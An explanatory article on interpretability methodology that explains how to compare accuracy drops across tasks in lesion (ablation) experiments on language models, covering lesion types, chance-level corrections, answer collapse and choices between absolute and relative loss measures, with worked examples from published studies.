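# How to compare accuracy drops across tasks with different baselines, chance levels and ceilings in lesion experiments on language models

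## What is a lesion experiment, and what does a drop in accuracy show?

A lesion experiment on a language model disables one part of the model and then measures what the damaged model can no longer do. Neuropsychologists reason in the same way about patients. If an injury to one region of the brain takes away a single ability, that region probably serves that ability. Machine-learning papers usually use the term "ablation" or "knockout" for a lesion. The intact model is the model without the lesion, and the intact accuracy is its share of correct answers on a task. The absolute loss is the intact accuracy minus the accuracy after the lesion, in percentage points.

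Researchers usually lesion a model to find out where in the model an ability is located. A drop in accuracy on one test after one lesion is weak evidence, because a badly damaged model fails at everything. Researchers therefore give the lesioned model several tasks and compare the drops in accuracy. Engineers who delete layers or weights to reduce the compute a model needs collect the same kind of data, and the two literatures overlap.

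### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For each position in the text it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose thousands of hidden units are the model's neurons. Heads and neurons do not overwrite the stream; they add to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this as

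z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives one score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Llama-3.1-8B, a model that recurs in lesion studies, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so 1,024 heads in all.

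Every part of the model adds a term to a sum, so a researcher can remove one term and the rest of the computation still runs. But later layers take the altered sum as input, so the effect of a lesion spreads beyond the part removed.

### Kinds of lesion

Something has to stand where the missing term was, and the common lesions differ in what that is.

- A zero lesion sets the part's output to zero.
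- A mean lesion sets it to its average over a set of texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.
- A replacement lesion (resample ablation, or activation patching) inserts the value that the part takes on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a model that processes "The Colosseum is in" with some activations copied from "The Louvre is in". This removes what distinguishes the two landmarks and leaves alone whatever the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a place.
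- A noise lesion adds random numbers to activations or weights.
- Layer removal takes out whole layers, so that the stream passes unchanged from the layer below the gap to the layer above it.

All of these lesions have two effects, which Li and Janson (2024) separate in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A lesion removes what the part had computed about the input, and it also inserts a value that later layers may treat as a sign of some other input, or that is unlike anything they received in training. Li and Janson call the second effect spoofing. To estimate it, they searched for the constant value that disturbed the model's predictions least. They tested GPT-2-small, a model from 2019, on sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median part, the best constant caused only 33.0% of the loss that a mean lesion caused and 11.1% of the loss that zeroing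 caused, so most of the loss from zeroing came from the inserted zeros.

GPT-2 may be an extreme case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean lesions in several models. The accuracy drops from the two lesions correlate at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose activations average close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose activations often do not. So in many newer models the choice between zero and mean hardly matters. This comparison doesn't show whether the best constant would do much less harm than either.

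The dose of a lesion is how much of the model it covers or how strongly it acts, such as the number of layers removed, the share of neurons silenced, or the size of the noise. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, applied four kinds of random damage at increasing doses. They added noise to every weight matrix in proportion to the spread of that matrix's values, set a random share of the weights to zero, silenced a random share of the MLP neurons, and removed random layers other than the first and last. Removed layers and noise have no common unit, so for the kinds of damage that vary continuously, they chose doses that reduced the model's above-chance performance on a separate set of questions to fixed levels, from 95% down to 8% of the intact model's.

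Even a lesion of fixed size can vary in strength across prompts. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied single neurons that help a model judge statements true or false. They placed each lesion on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value for the statement, 0 means its true-or-false signal is gone, and −1 is its value for the opposite answer. Zero and mean lesions landed at different points on this scale for different prompts.

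A large enough lesion anywhere will harm almost any task, so a targeted lesion needs a comparison. The standard control is random damage, meaning lesions of the same size and kind at randomly chosen places. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) explains that this control separates the effect of a structured lesion from the effect of removing parameters at all. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) also lesions the units that are least active during the task as a further control.

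A control lesion of random parts of the same size shows how much of a drop depends on which parts were targeted. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), a full-strength targeted lesion of one component of attention in the small model Gemma-3-1B cut the average length of responses from 27.4 to 2.9, while random lesions of the same size left it at 27.3. The difference was much smaller in the grammar experiments in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. A mean lesion of the 1% of units selected for a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by 7.88% on average, and the same lesion of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the drop would have occurred with random units.

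Parts downstream of a lesion can also compensate for some of its effect, which makes the accuracy drop smaller on the tasks where they do so. When McGrath and colleagues lesioned single attention layers in the middle of a 7-billion-parameter model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) documents the same effect across model sizes and families, though the compensation is always incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues trace it to parts that already counteract the lesioned signal in the intact model and do so less when that signal weakens.

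### How a task becomes an accuracy

Researchers score a language model's answers in two main ways. In likelihood scoring, which is usual for multiple choice, they compute the probability that the model assigns to each option's letter or full text, and count the item as correct if the right option has the highest probability. The model doesn't write an answer. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer token by token, and a program checks it against the reference answer, often for an exact match.

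The same question can be scored by either procedure. Wang and Bagci tested the model on each of their 16 tasks both ways, by ranking the candidate answers and by asking the model to write only the answer. They also asked for the answer inside a fixed template, and counted a correct answer in a broken template as wrong. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removes layers from the model and tests it on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, using two variants of likelihood scoring and one of generation. Which layers appear to matter depends on the scoring method.

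Both procedures mark each item right or wrong, although the underlying quantities are continuous. In likelihood scoring, for example, an item's answer margin is the score of the correct option minus the score of the best wrong one. Accuracy is the share of items with a margin above zero, so a lesion that shifts the margins changes accuracy only if some of them cross zero.

Suppose that an intact model answers every item of two tasks correctly, with a margin of 0.5 on each item of task A and 3 on each item of task B, and that a lesion reduces every margin by 1. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on task A but stays at 100% on task B, even though the lesion reduced the margins equally. In real tasks the margins vary from item to item, so accuracy declines gradually, but the size of the drop still depends on how many items were close to the threshold before the lesion. Heimersheim and Nanda warn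 of errors in both directions. A part that contributes a lot can look irrelevant because removing it pushes no item over the threshold, and one of many contributors can look like the only one because removing it happens to push items over.

A drop in accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a lesion lowers the log-probability of the correct answer, as results in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) suggest. The lesions were found using a storytelling task, and the lesioned models were then tested on MMLU. Across 54 lesions, the log-probability of the correct answer letter fell by a median of 0.89 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies the probability by about 0.41. One lesion of Qwen3.5-9B lowered it by only 0.35 nats, a factor of about 0.70 and the smallest drop among the Qwen3.5 models. Yet the same lesion reduced accuracy on world-history questions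 from 90.7% to 53.2%. The two measurements do not cover quite the same items, since the log-probability is averaged over two subjects.

Generation adds more thresholds. If the model always writes its most probable token, as in Wang and Bagci's experiments, the correct token has to rank first at every step where only one continuation is acceptable. In a long chain of reasoning, an early error can also change everything after it.

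### From unequal drops to location

Lesion studies infer that if a lesion lowers accuracy more on task A than on task B, the lesioned part matters more for A. For example, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads whose removal most harmed GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model solves in writing. Zeroing the top five heads lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on GSM8K and by 1.0 point on the average of four general benchmarks. Zeroing only two of the five caused most of the damage, a loss of 35%. Bair and colleagues take a drop in accuracy as a sign that the head did computation specific to the task, and conclude that transformers organise some abilities in small, specialised sets of heads.

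Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make the same kind of argument using neurons. They took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and for each one replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important to it with values from an altered version of the problem. Across six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

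When a lesion harms one task and spares another, the result is called a dissociation. If a second lesion does the reverse, the two results form a double dissociation. For two kinds of grammar, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) requires that a lesion of the parts tied to each kind lower accuracy on that kind more than a random lesion or a lesion of the parts tied to the other kind does.

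Besides location, differences in chance level and intact accuracy also produce unequal drops between tasks. If a lesion completely removes an ability, a yes/no task with an intact accuracy of 90% drops by only about 40 points, because guessing still gives 50%, while an open-answer task with the same intact accuracy drops by all 90. A task that the intact model gets right 30% of the time can drop by at most 30 points.

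Tasks also differ in answer format, and ranking a few given options demands less of a damaged model than producing the answer in the required form. These differences tend to occur together. Wang and Bagci observe that in earlier studies of damaged models, the task reported as fragile usually required a generated answer scored by exact match, while the robust one was usually multiple choice with a chance level of 25–50%. Results from layer removal fit this pattern. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) finds that losing a single layer harms mathematics and code far more than summarisation, and that generated reasoning is fragile while classification benchmarks are relatively robust.

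Han and colleagues' design removes much of this because intact accuracy was nearly equal across their four domains (81% to 85%) and every task was next-token prediction. Their central contrast is therefore hard to attribute to format or starting accuracy. Comparing how much each domain lost when its own neurons were lesioned is less reliable. Lesioning the neurons for formal reasoning lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0 points, while lesioning those for social reasoning lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9. The smaller drop might mean that social reasoning is less concentrated in a few neurons, or only that its items had wider margins.

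The tasks that Bair and colleagues compare differ in both format and chance level. GSM8K requires a written solution, and a guess is almost never right. The comparison average covers HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which are all multiple choice and have a combined chance level of roughly 31%. Chance cannot explain why this average fell by only 1.0 point, because a score well above chance would have had room to fall further. Format is a more serious alternative explanation, since the lesion might impair the writing of long solutions rather than mathematics. But lesioning the heads found on GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a set of sums that Bair and colleagues list among the multiple-choice datasets. This large drop on a mathematical task that requires no long written solution favours their reading.

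Bair and colleagues found a contrasting case in the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Zeroing a single head lowered accuracy to about 25%, which is chance, on both MMLU and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that uses the same four-option format. Accuracy on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge held up. If the drop showed where knowledge is stored, one attention head would hold the model's knowledge of dozens of academic subjects. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles the question format instead.

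## How is the chance level subtracted, and which chance level is right?

Guessing gives higher accuracy on some tasks than on others, so researchers often subtract the chance level before comparing lesions across tasks. The usual formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Choosing the chance level is harder, because a lesion can change how the language model guesses.

### The all-or-none guessing model

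Suppose that a language model knows the answers to a share p of the items in a task and always gets those right. On the other items it has no information at all, so it guesses, and each guess succeeds with probability g. Its accuracy a is then

a = p + (1 − p)g.

The second term is the share of items that the model gets right by luck. Subtracting g from both sides gives a − g = p(1 − g), and so

p = (a − g) / (1 − g).

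This is the normalised accuracy, which is 0 for a model that only guesses and 1 for a perfect score. If the all-or-none model is right, it estimates the share of items that the language model answers without guessing. A language model with 80% accuracy on a two-option task would then answer 60 out of 100 items without guessing, guess on the other 40 and get 20 of those right.

The table applies the formula to three tasks on which the intact model scores 80% and a lesioned model scores 50%.

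| Task | Chance (g) | Normalised accuracy at 80% | Normalised accuracy at 50% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.60 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.733 | 0.333 | 0.40 |
| Open answer | 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.30 |

The absolute loss is 30 points on every task, but the lesion removed all of the model's above-chance accuracy on the first task and less than half of it on the third. The formula divides a loss of accuracy by 1 − g, so each point counts double on a two-option task. Sampling error grows by the same factor. With 100 items, the standard error of accuracy under random guessing is 5.0 points for two options and 4.3 points for four, or 0.10 and 0.06 on the normalised scale.

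A lesion can break the assumptions behind the formula, one of which is that the model either knows an answer or guesses among all the options. A damaged model might still rule out two of the four options on every item and guess between the remaining two. It would score 50%, and the formula would give 0.33, although the model doesn't know a single answer for certain. Statistical models that allow for partial evidence don't make this assumption. A lesion might also leave the knowledge intact but disrupt the step that turns it into an answer letter, in which case the formula counts known items as unknown. Comparisons of the intact and lesioned models usually use the same g for both, which is wrong if the lesion changes how the model answers when it doesn't know.

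### Earlier and current uses

The formula long predates language models. Test designers use it to correct exam scores for guessing, and psychophysicists use it to correct detection rates for faint signals. Toxicologists call it Abbott's formula and use it to correct the death rate of poisoned insects for deaths that would have happened anyway. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form, but its chance level is the agreement expected if each rater used every category as often as they actually did and ignored what they were rating.

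Evaluations of language models have not always corrected for chance. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, compares models by the percentage change in their uncorrected scores. Gopher scores 60.0% on MMLU and the earlier GPT-3 scores 43.9%, so Gopher is 37% better by that measure. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so Gopher is 35.0 points above chance and GPT-3 is 18.9 points above, which makes Gopher 85% better on the corrected scores.

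Some newer benchmarks have the correction built in. CORE averages "centred accuracy", another name for normalised accuracy, over 22 tasks from the DataComp for Language Models suite (DCLM, 2024). *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) multiplies this average by 100. Without the correction, a model that had learned nothing would still score about 50 on each two-option task, and each such task would add about 2.3 points to the average.

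*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) applies the same idea to damage inside networks. Jiang trained small networks, some of them transformers, on three symbolic tasks. In Parity, the network tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. In S3, it tracks the result of successive reorderings of three objects. In Dyck-2, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested, up to a depth of ten. The tasks have 2, 6 and 11 possible answers, so chance accuracy under uniform guessing is 1/2, 1/6 and 1/11. A network that falls from 100% to chance would lose 50 points on Parity, 83 on S3 and 91 on Dyck-2. Jiang divides each loss by the intact network's accuracy minus chance, so all three losses become 1.

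This puts Parity and S3 on one scale. Jiang searched the activations for directions from which a simple classifier could read the answer, and deleted them while the network ran. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the network lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of its above-chance accuracy. When Jiang deleted the same number of random directions, the loss was at most 0.039. No plausible choice of chance level would close a gap this large, but the choice would matter more when comparing 0.78 with 0.98.

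### What counts as chance?

Consider a model whose answers have nothing to do with the questions. Let q₁ be the share of items on which option 1 is correct and r₁ the share of items on which the model chooses option 1, and so on for all k options. The model's expected accuracy is

g = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + q_k r_k.

If the model guesses uniformly, every r is 1/k. The q's add up to 1, so g is also 1/k, however unevenly the correct answers are spread over the options (Yauney and Mimno, 2024, *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*). Uniform guessing is the most common definition of chance, partly because researchers can work out the chance level from the format alone. Often they can look it up instead. *SMELT* (2026), for example, takes the chance level of each CORE task from the "Random baseline" field in the DCLM suite's metadata.

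One number per task is not enough if items differ in how many options they have. Yauney and Mimno mention a set of logic puzzles with between two and five possible answers. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning in microeconomics, handles such cases item by item. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer to a question with k options costs 1/(k − 1) points, so a uniform guesser averages zero on every item. When all items have the same k, the average score is

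a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which is the normalised accuracy again.

When the number of options, k, varies between items, scoring by item and subtracting the average chance level give different results. Suppose that half the items in a task have two options and half have five, so that the average chance level is 35%. One lesion leaves accuracy at 100% on the five-option items but reduces it to chance on the two-option items. Overall accuracy is then 75%, and subtracting the average chance level gives a normalised accuracy of 0.62. A second lesion does the reverse, giving an accuracy of 60% and a normalised accuracy of 0.38, even though both lesions reduce accuracy to chance on half the items. The scoring rule in *STEER-ME* gives 0.50 in both cases, because it doesn't give extra weight to the items that are harder to guess.

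A stricter definition sets chance at the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is the largest of the q's. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) use it in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* to compare transformers on a range of formal tasks. In one task, Majority, the model must say whether at least half the digits in a binary string are ones. Ties count as "yes" and are common in short strings, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 64% on strings of eight digits and 52% on strings of 256. With chance at 1/2, that model would earn a normalised accuracy of 0.28 on the eight-digit strings. Under the stricter definition it earns 0, and no model that ignores its input can expect to score higher.

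However, this definition gives too low a score to a model that guesses uniformly. Such a model gets 50% on the same eight-digit strings, which is a normalised accuracy of −0.39. Neither definition is right for every damaged model. The best constant answer is the safer chance level for claiming that some ability survived a lesion, and uniform guessing is safer for claiming that none did.

The same question arises for Jiang's Dyck-2 task, where 1/11 is the score of a uniform guesser. A network that always gives the most common depth would do better if some depths occur more often than others. The imbalance is clearer in Jiang's task of counting open brackets in Python code, where only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred in 2,000 pieces of code. Jiang therefore also reports balanced accuracy, which is calculated by measuring accuracy separately for each correct label and averaging the results.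 A constant answer is right on all items with one label and wrong on all the others, so with seven labels it gets a balanced accuracy of 1/7 however common its label is. In this task, balanced and ordinary accuracy differed by up to 0.55.

### The best of several guesses

Chance levels are averages, and a particular guesser can be lucky. This matters when researchers try several versions of an experiment and report one of them. Yauney and Mimno study the case of a researcher who tries t prompts on the same n items and keeps the best. They propose to compare the result with the expected maximum of t random guessers,

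(1/n) Σ m [F(m)^t − F(m − 1)^t],

where the sum runs over m from 0 to n and F(m) is the probability that a single guesser gets at most m items right. On 100 two-option items, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. On 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that figure.

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks with up to 200 prompts, and chose the models and tasks to make the test hard. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small for 2024, and were compressed further. The best prompt beat uniform guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the expected maximum. In published results from stronger models, that share was between 3% and 10%.

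In a lesion study, the same correction applies when a researcher tries several prompts on the damaged model and reports the best score as evidence that the ability survived. Searches for the most harmful lesion have the opposite bias because they select the lowest score. With two options, the distribution of chance scores is symmetric, so if ten lesions all reduce a model to independent guessing on 100 items, the lowest score will average 42.5%, and that lesion will look worse than the other nine by chance alone. Testing the selected lesion on new items removes the bias.

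Yauney and Mimno propose replacing the usual baseline with the expected maximum. It works well as a threshold for whether a score is better than guessing. It is less suitable as the g in normalised accuracy, because it depends on the number of items and attempts. Two tasks with the same format would get different zero points just because one has more questions.

### When a lesioned model always gives the same answer

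A damaged model may stop guessing evenly and give the same letter every time. Its accuracy is then the share of items on which that letter is correct.

On a four-option test, the correct answer might be A for 31% of items, B for 26%, C for 23% and D for 20%. A lesioned model that always answers "A" scores 31%, and one that always answers "D" scores 20%. If chance is set at 1/4, their normalised accuracies are 0.08 and −0.07. Neither model is using the questions, but a researcher might conclude from the 0.08 that the first lesion spared a little of the ability.

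The error is more serious when it differs between tasks. Suppose the intact model scores 60% on both a history test and a chemistry test, and the correct answer is A for 35% of the history items and 15% of the chemistry items. A lesion that makes the model answer "A" to everything lowers its score by 25 points on history and 45 on chemistry, so it appears to harm chemistry more. Subtracting 1/4 from both scores does not remove this difference, because the two tests have the same format and therefore get the same correction.

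Researchers can detect the problem by counting how often the intact and the lesioned model choose each option and comparing the counts with how often each option is correct. If the lesioned model chooses A on 98% of items, its accuracy mostly depends on how often A is correct. Splitting accuracy by correct answer also reveals the problem, because the model scores nearly 100% on items where A is correct and nearly 0% on the rest.

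Partial collapse is harder to see but leaves a trace in the same counts. Suppose that on the test above, the lesioned model still knows 40% of the items, spread evenly over the four letters, and answers "A" to all the others. Its accuracy is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.586.

With chance set at 0.25, the normalised accuracy is 0.45, which is too high. Using 0.31, the true success rate of the model's guesses, gives the correct value of 0.40. The answer counts give a second estimate of the share of items the model knows. If the model knows some answers and says "A" to the rest, this share is the share of answers other than A divided by the share of items on which A is wrong. The model chooses A on 72.4% of items, so the estimate is 0.276/0.69 = 0.40. If the two estimates disagree, the model is not answering in this way.

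Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction automatically. It treats the answer key and the language model as two raters, so the chance level is the sum q₁r₁ + … + q_k r_k, with the r's taken from the model's actual answers. If the model always gives the same letter, this sum equals its accuracy and kappa is 0. In the example of partial collapse, kappa is 0.42, much closer to the true 0.40 than the 0.45 we get by assuming uniform guessing. It isn't exact because it treats all the model's answers, including answers that weren't guesses, as its guessing pattern. Kappa also gives the intact and the lesioned model different chance levels. That's appropriate if the lesion changed how the model guesses, but part of a change in kappa can come from the chance level, so researchers should also report the accuracy and the answer counts.

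Changing the test is better than correcting the scores afterwards. If researchers present each four-option question four times, with the correct answer once in each position, a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly 25%. This takes four times as much computation, and the four versions are not independent items when calculating the standard error. Randomising the order of the options once takes less computation and balances the positions of the correct answers on average.

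Reordering the options does not help when the model ranks their full text. In CORE's multiple-choice tasks, the model's answer is the option with the lowest average loss per token, so a damaged model that ignores the question may favour whichever option has the most predictable wording. Its choices would be spread over all the positions, so counting the answers at each position would not reveal the problem. One way to estimate chance here is to run the lesioned model on the options without the question, because its score then cannot come from reading the question.

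### Scores below chance

A model that guesses at random scores below the chance level about half the time, so a slightly negative normalised accuracy needs no special explanation. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which uses CORE, keeps negative values and interprets them as performance below chance. The alternative is to clip them to zero, on the grounds that a model can't know less about a task than a random guesser does.

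Clipping negative scores to zero biases the average upward, because it raises below-chance scores but leaves above-chance scores unchanged. For pure guessing, the clipped score averages about 0.04 on 100 two-option items and about 0.02 on 100 four-option items. Averaging over many tasks or lesions does not remove this bias, so a completely destroyed ability will seem to survive slightly, and more so on tasks with fewer options. Negative values should therefore stay in any average, even if a chart cuts them off for legibility.

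A score far below chance is unlikely to be bad luck. Suppose a lesioned model gets 18% on 400 four-option items. The standard error for a uniform guesser is 2.2 points, so the score is more than three standard errors below chance. The model may have collapsed to a letter that is rarely correct, or it may be drawn to a certain kind of wrong answer, such as an option that repeats words from the question. Under the all-or-none model, the share of known items cannot be negative, so a reliably negative corrected score means that the assumption about guessing is wrong for this task and the formula no longer measures the ability that remains after the lesion.

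With two options, a score below chance can be evidence that an ability survived. A model that gets only 10% of yes/no questions right must be distinguishing the two cases most of the time but giving the opposite answer. Its normalised accuracy is −0.80. Clipping this to zero would record the ability as lost, even though the lesion had disturbed only the link between the judgement and the answer word.

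The lowest possible normalised accuracy is −g/(1 − g), which is −1 for two options, −1/3 for four and 0 for an open task. If a lesioned model gets every answer on a task wrong, the task's negative contribution to an average over tasks is therefore three times as large with two options as with four. A low mean may come from one such extreme value, so it is worth checking the scores for individual tasks.

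### Written answers to questions with listed options

A researcher may show the model four options, let it write its answer freely, and check whether the text names the right one. The chance level then depends on what the model writes when it can't solve the question. It is 1/4 if the model always names one of the options at random, and close to 0 if the lesion has left it writing fragments of text.

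The all-or-none model extends to the cases in between. Let V be the share of items on which the model names any of the k options, whether right or wrong, and assume that it always gives a valid answer when it knows one. Uniform guessing on the other valid answers then leads to

p = (a − V/k) / (1 − 1/k).

This extends the scoring rule from *STEER-ME* by giving an invalid answer zero points instead of a penalty, like a blank on an exam. Suppose a lesioned model names one of the four options on 60% of items and the correct one on 20%. Setting chance to 1/4 gives a score of −0.07, setting it to 0 gives 0.20, and the extended formula gives 0.07. Readers can't choose among these scores from the 20% accuracy alone, so researchers should always report the share of valid answers with it.

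In their tests of large language models, Altabaa and colleagues counted refusals and wrongly formatted answers as errors but still subtracted a fixed chance level, the accuracy of the best constant answer. A model that never produced a valid answer to a balanced yes/no task would therefore score −1, the same as a model that gave the wrong yes/no answer to every question.

For tasks whose answer is a whole sequence, such as all the digits of a sum, Altabaa and colleagues set chance to 0. A constant sequence would occasionally be right, but models that fail at these tasks generally score near 0. The one exception they found involved balanced strings of a single type of bracket, where the model has to list, after each bracket, every symbol that could legally come next. They trained small transformers on a version of this task with no limit on nesting depth, in which always giving the same sequence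 of lists scores about 25% on long strings. Models that failed on strings of at least 128 bracket pairs scored between 20% and 33%. With chance set to 0, these scores look like partial ability, but setting it to 25% puts the rescaled scores between −0.07 and 0.11.

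## Should the loss be absolute or relative to the intact model?

Subtracting chance gives every task the same zero point, but the intact model still scores higher on some tasks than on others. A lesion might take 15 points from a task the intact model almost always gets right and 15 points from one it often fails. Whether those losses reflect equal damage depends on how we think damage affects accuracy.

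### One lesion, several measures

Suppose task A is four-option multiple choice and a lesion lowers accuracy on it from 95% to 80%. Task B requires open answers, so chance accuracy is about 0%, and the same lesion lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%.

| Measure | Task A | Task B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 15 points | 15 points | Equal |
| Loss of normalised accuracy | 20 points | 15 points | A |
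| Relative loss | 15.8% | 25.0% | B |
| Loss of above-chance accuracy | 21.4% | 25.0% | B |
| Growth in errors | 4.0-fold | 1.4-fold | A |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.56 | 0.61 | A |
| Fall in log-odds of normalised accuracy | 1.63 | 0.61 | A |

Which task lost more depends on the measure. B lost a larger share of the intact model's accuracy, but A's error rate grew by a larger factor, from 5% to 20%, compared with 40% to 55% on B. The log-odds of a correct answer, ln(a / (1 − a)) where a is accuracy, also fell more on A (from 2.94 to 1.39) than on B (from 0.41 to −0.20).

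Above-chance retention is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the lesion, so it is 0.79 on A and 0.75 on B. It doesn't matter whether we normalise the two accuracies before dividing them. If a is the intact accuracy, a′ the lesioned accuracy and g the chance level, then

[(a′ − g)/(1 − g)] / [(a − g)/(1 − g)] = (a′ − g)/(a − g),

because the factor 1 − g cancels. It also cancels in the growth of errors, which is why A's errors grow fourfold with or without the correction for guessing.

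For normalised accuracies, the fall in log-odds is the sum of two terms:

fall in log-odds = −ln(retention) + ln(growth in errors).

For A this is 0.24 + 1.39 = 1.63, and for B it is 0.29 + 0.32 = 0.61. The retention term is slightly larger for B, so A's fall is larger only because its errors were so rare before the lesion.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses both relative and absolute losses to study lesions of circuits, small sets of parts that seem to carry out a task. It measures how necessary a circuit is by dividing the extra accuracy lost, compared with a random lesion, by the intact accuracy. To measure how specific the circuit is, it compares losses in raw points. If random lesions did no harm, tasks A and B would have different necessity scores (0.16 and 0.25) despite losing the same number of points.

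Reversals also occur in published data. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when Wang and Bagci corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. In one case, a longer prompt rather than a lesion lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU, so GSM8K looked more fragile. As shares of above-chance accuracy, the losses were 48% on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU, which reverses the order. These figures imply that the model started about 71 points above chance on GSM8K and about 29 on MMLU.

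### What each measure assumes about damage

Let p be the share of items that the intact model knows and p′ the share that the lesioned model knows, both corrected for guessing. Each measure gives the same value for every task if damage follows a particular rule:

- Constant number of items lost: p′ = p − k
- Constant share of known items lost: p′ = sp
- Constant factor on errors: 1 − p′ = f(1 − p)
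- Constant shift in log-odds: p′/(1 − p′) = r × p/(1 − p)

These rules give very different predictions for the same damage. With the values of k, s, f and r from task A, task B should fall from 60% to 40% under a constant number, to 47% under a constant share, and to 23% under a constant shift in log-odds. A constant factor on errors would give B an error rate of 160%, which is impossible. B actually fell to 45%, which is more damage than A suffered under the constant-share rule, but less under the other three and much less under the log-odds rule.

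A lesion would remove the same number of correct answers from each task if it disabled an ability that equally many items in each task need. For example, one item in ten in each task might require reading a date, which the lesioned model can no longer do. Evidence for a constant loss would be that the model fails one identifiable kind of item in both tasks and answers the rest as before. The loss can't be constant across all tasks, because a model can't lose more correct answers than it gave before the lesion.

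Psychologists have had the same dispute about human memory. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, give the example of one group that learns eight items and another that learns four, and each group then forgets two. The absolute losses are equal, but the relative losses are 25% and 50%. Rivera-Lares and colleagues prefer the absolute loss because dividing by the starting score makes the result depend on that score. The opposing view, which *Measuring forgetting* traces to the psychologist Loftus, compares forgetting to radioactive decay. A large and a small lump of the same material lose the same share of their atoms per hour, so counting the atoms lost would make the large lump seem to decay faster.

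The experiments do not settle the matter. In each of two experiments, Rivera-Lares and colleagues played 30 short pieces of music to 60 students, once or twice, and tested recognition immediately, after an hour and after a day. They found no evidence that a second hearing changed the rate of forgetting. But they analysed the results with logistic regression, where an equal rate means an equal shift in log-odds, not an equal number of forgotten pieces. The estimates were also imprecise. In the first experiment, the second hearing gave an initial advantage of 0.73 in log-odds, and the 95% interval for the change in that advantage over a day was more than 1.1 wide.

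Suppose a lesion knocks out each item with the same probability q, whether or not the intact model knew it, and never repairs an item that the intact model got wrong. Accuracy then falls from p to p′ = p(1 − q), so retention, p′/p, is 1 − q on every task, however many items the intact model knew.

Medical statisticians have studied this reasoning because doctors need to apply trial results to patients with a different initial risk. In 1958 Mindel Sheps proposed measuring the effect of a harmful treatment by dividing the proportion of people who escape the harm with the treatment by the proportion who escape it without. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) explains when that ratio stays constant. For example, if some people carry genes that make them react to penicillin, and these genes are unrelated to their other risks of a severe allergic reaction,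 the drug reduces the proportion without a reaction by the same factor in every group with the same proportion of carriers. A lesion is like a harmful treatment, and a correct answer is like a patient without a reaction, so Sheps's argument favours retention.

Both conditions can fail for language models. Lesions repair some items, and a guess can turn a wrong answer into a right one. More seriously, knockouts probably depend on how hard the items are for the intact model. Wang and Bagci found that tasks with smaller answer margins lost their above-chance accuracy sooner, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73 between margin and robustness. Intact accuracy was a weaker predictor of robustness in six of seven models. Retention therefore adjusts for the intact model's above-chance accuracy but not for its answer margins.

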